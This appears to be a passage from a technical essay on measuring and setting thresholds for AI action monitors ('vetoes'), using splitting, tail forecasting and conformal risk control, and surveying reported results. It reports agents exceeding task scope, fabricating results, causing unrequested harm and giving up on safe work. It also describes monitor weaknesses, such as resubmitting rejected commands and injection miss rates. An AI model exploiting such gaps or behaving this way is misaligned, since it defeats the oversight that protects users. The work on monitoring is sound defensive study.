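Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. To test a veto, one could start with 1,000 harmful commands, keep the 100 with the lowest harm estimates, and generate variations that score at least as low. Each stage reaches commands ten times rarer, so six stages reach one in a million with fewer than 6,000 estimates. The final probability is of little use unless the variations stay harmful and follow the distribution of commands in use.

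In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to commercial models without access to their weights. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts were strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

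A language model that reasons before answering can also give different verdicts on the same command, so an agent may get a rejected command approved by submitting it again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of variation in chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most probable words. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

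Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful answers directly would take. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. Their method requires the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one wording is weak evidence about another.

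### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted failures in large deployments from the worst results of a small test. For each query, they measured the probability p of an unwanted behaviour and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to expect a score that high, and fitted a straight line through the points.

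For a veto, p would be the probability of allowing a given harmful command. Suppose the worst command in 100 passes with probability 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.1%. If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of commands multiplies −ln p by 0.75, so the worst command in 100,000 should pass about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000. When they forecast the probability that a model would give specific dangerous instructions, their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

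The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a stable group of users, but an agent that learns from refusals will change what it proposes. A tenfold error is also large for an operator trying to distinguish a miss rate of 0.1% from 1%.

### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold from held-out data without assuming that the estimates are true probabilities. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate phone apps. The operator chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable share of actions that are both harmful and allowed. They then label n actions that played no part in training the estimator, and count how many harmful ones each possible threshold would let through. The rule picks the highest threshold for which

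(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions, so it is set just below the tenth-lowest harm estimate among the harmful ones. If that estimate is 0.3%, the threshold is just under 0.3%, even if actions rated at 0.3% cause harm half the time.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled actions and the next action is equally likely. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next action being a miss, so the threshold is no looser than the one the operator would choose with labels for all 1,000 actions, including the next one. At most ten of the 1,000 are therefore misses. The next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it is a miss is at most 1%.

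This guarantee is equally strong whether the posterior is good or bad. But a good posterior separates harmful actions from harmless ones, so the veto can meet the same limit on missed harm with fewer false alarms.

The budget covers all actions, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a low miss rate. If only five of the 999 actions are harmful, allowing everything gives (5 + 1) / 1,000, or 0.6%, which meets a 1% budget even though the miss rate is 100%. To limit the miss rate itself, the operator has to apply the rule to harmful actions alone. With Anthropic's 52 real cases, the smallest budget the formula allows is 1/53, or 1.9%, and that requires a threshold that catches all 52.

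A budget of 0.1% requires 999 harmful cases, fewer than the 3,000 in the table above, because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of cases the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter version, which limits the error rate among released outputs with a stated confidence. With 1,000 released outputs and 95% confidence, its standard bound adds 4.3 percentage points to the observed error rate.

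An average guarantee also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular action. A veto could miss every harmful deletion of live storage and still meet a 1% budget, if it catches everything else and such deletions make up less than 1% of actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reduces this problem by giving each kind of field in an agent's commands its own threshold and budget, and pooling the high-risk kinds that have too few examples. But dividing the labelled cases into more groups leaves fewer in each. The PocketOS delete command may have had no close precedent, and for such a command the operator can rely only on the posterior.

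### Conformal methods when the data shift

A new agent or a new hosting company breaks exchangeability. A weighted version of the method uses importance weighting, as in recalibration, so a labelled action counts for more if such actions are more common in the new environment. If w is an action's weight, the condition becomes

(total weight of misses + w of the new action) / (total weight of labelled actions + w of the new action) ≤ α

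Suppose 999 labelled actions have an average weight of 1 and a new action has a weight of 50. Even with no misses, the left side is 50 / 1,049, or 4.8%. No threshold meets a 1% budget, so the veto blocks the action. This caution is sensible because the action was rare in the labelled data. But the operator has to know the weights, which correct only for a change in the mix of actions.

An adaptive version changes the threshold after every action:

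new threshold = old threshold + η × (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the veto has just allowed a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With a 1% budget, a miss lowers the threshold 99 times as much as any other result raises it. Over a long run, the share of misses stays close to the budget or below it, even if the agent adapts. However, the veto learns only from harm that has already happened and that someone has noticed. During a quiet period it keeps raising the threshold, which is a bad policy when a single miss can destroy a database.

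*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) keeps the risk within a set limit throughout a stream of questions, and refuses to act if no threshold can achieve this. It found a valid threshold on only one of eight question-answering benchmarks with a 5% limit, and on three with a 10% limit. Refusing on the others was correct, but an agent behind a veto this strict would get little done, and even 5% is a loose limit for harmful actions.

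### Results for vetoes on agents

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested four vetoes on 324 actions by agents using desktop computers. Each veto labelled actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and blocked the last two kinds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the most accurate at 79.9%. Its scores imply that it allowed about 24 of the 244 actions it should have blocked, so it allowed at most about 19% of the 128 unsafe ones. DeAction, a veto from an earlier study, labelled only 21% of unsafe actions as unsafe, though it may have blocked others as unrelated.

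Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers also used Gemini to write 217 of the 324 actions. On 58 actions from tasks with planted hazards, Gemini's accuracy was 50%, compared with 57% for GPT 5.1.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 such tasks. In one, it had to clear YouTube entries from a browser's history without deleting anything else. Without a veto, the agent finished 17 tasks unsafely and 28 safely. With Gemini as the veto, it finished 15 unsafely, because the veto led it to a safe solution in one case and stopped it in another. The veto also stopped one run that had been safe without it, so the number of safe completions stayed at 28.

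Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, had more success with a system that adds written rules to a coding agent's instructions but can't block an action, so it isn't strictly a veto. They derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures and ran the agent 300 times with the rules and 300 times without them, on 100 new tasks that each contained one planted problem. Abnormal behaviour, such as exceeding the task's scope or reporting made-up results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7% of runs, and full success rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But 55 of the 300 runs with the rules lost harmless work, usually because the agent gave up on steps it could have completed safely. The reviewers could see which runs used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

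Developers' own figures look better. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for Auto-review, which caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, and approved 99.1% of the actions sent to it for review. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, however, 5.83% of injection attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% succeeded with full access. If Auto-review was the only relevant difference, it missed about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with 0.7% of injections in OpenAI's test. Anthropic is a competitor, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, but the gap is another reason not to rely on one set of test cases.

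Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used the automatic veto and 6.3% of those that used manual approval. A language model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the veto may not account for the whole difference.

Anthropic's veto and those in *OSGuard* are language models following written instructions, and *AgentGuard* is a set of rules. None of these results comes from a posterior or an ensemble, and none of the three compares a Bayesian estimator with a plain classifier on the same actions. The results are a baseline that a Bayesian veto would have to beat.

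Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suits that comparison because the veto and the testers judged the same commands. The veto blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the veto allowed, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

To compare two estimators this way, the operator should first set their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise the stricter one could miss fewer harmful actions just by vetoing more. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful actions, the plain classifier misses 60 that the Bayesian estimator catches, and the Bayesian estimator misses 30 that the classifier catches. That would be strong evidence for the Bayesian estimator. With 52 actions, the same proportions would give about three misses against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
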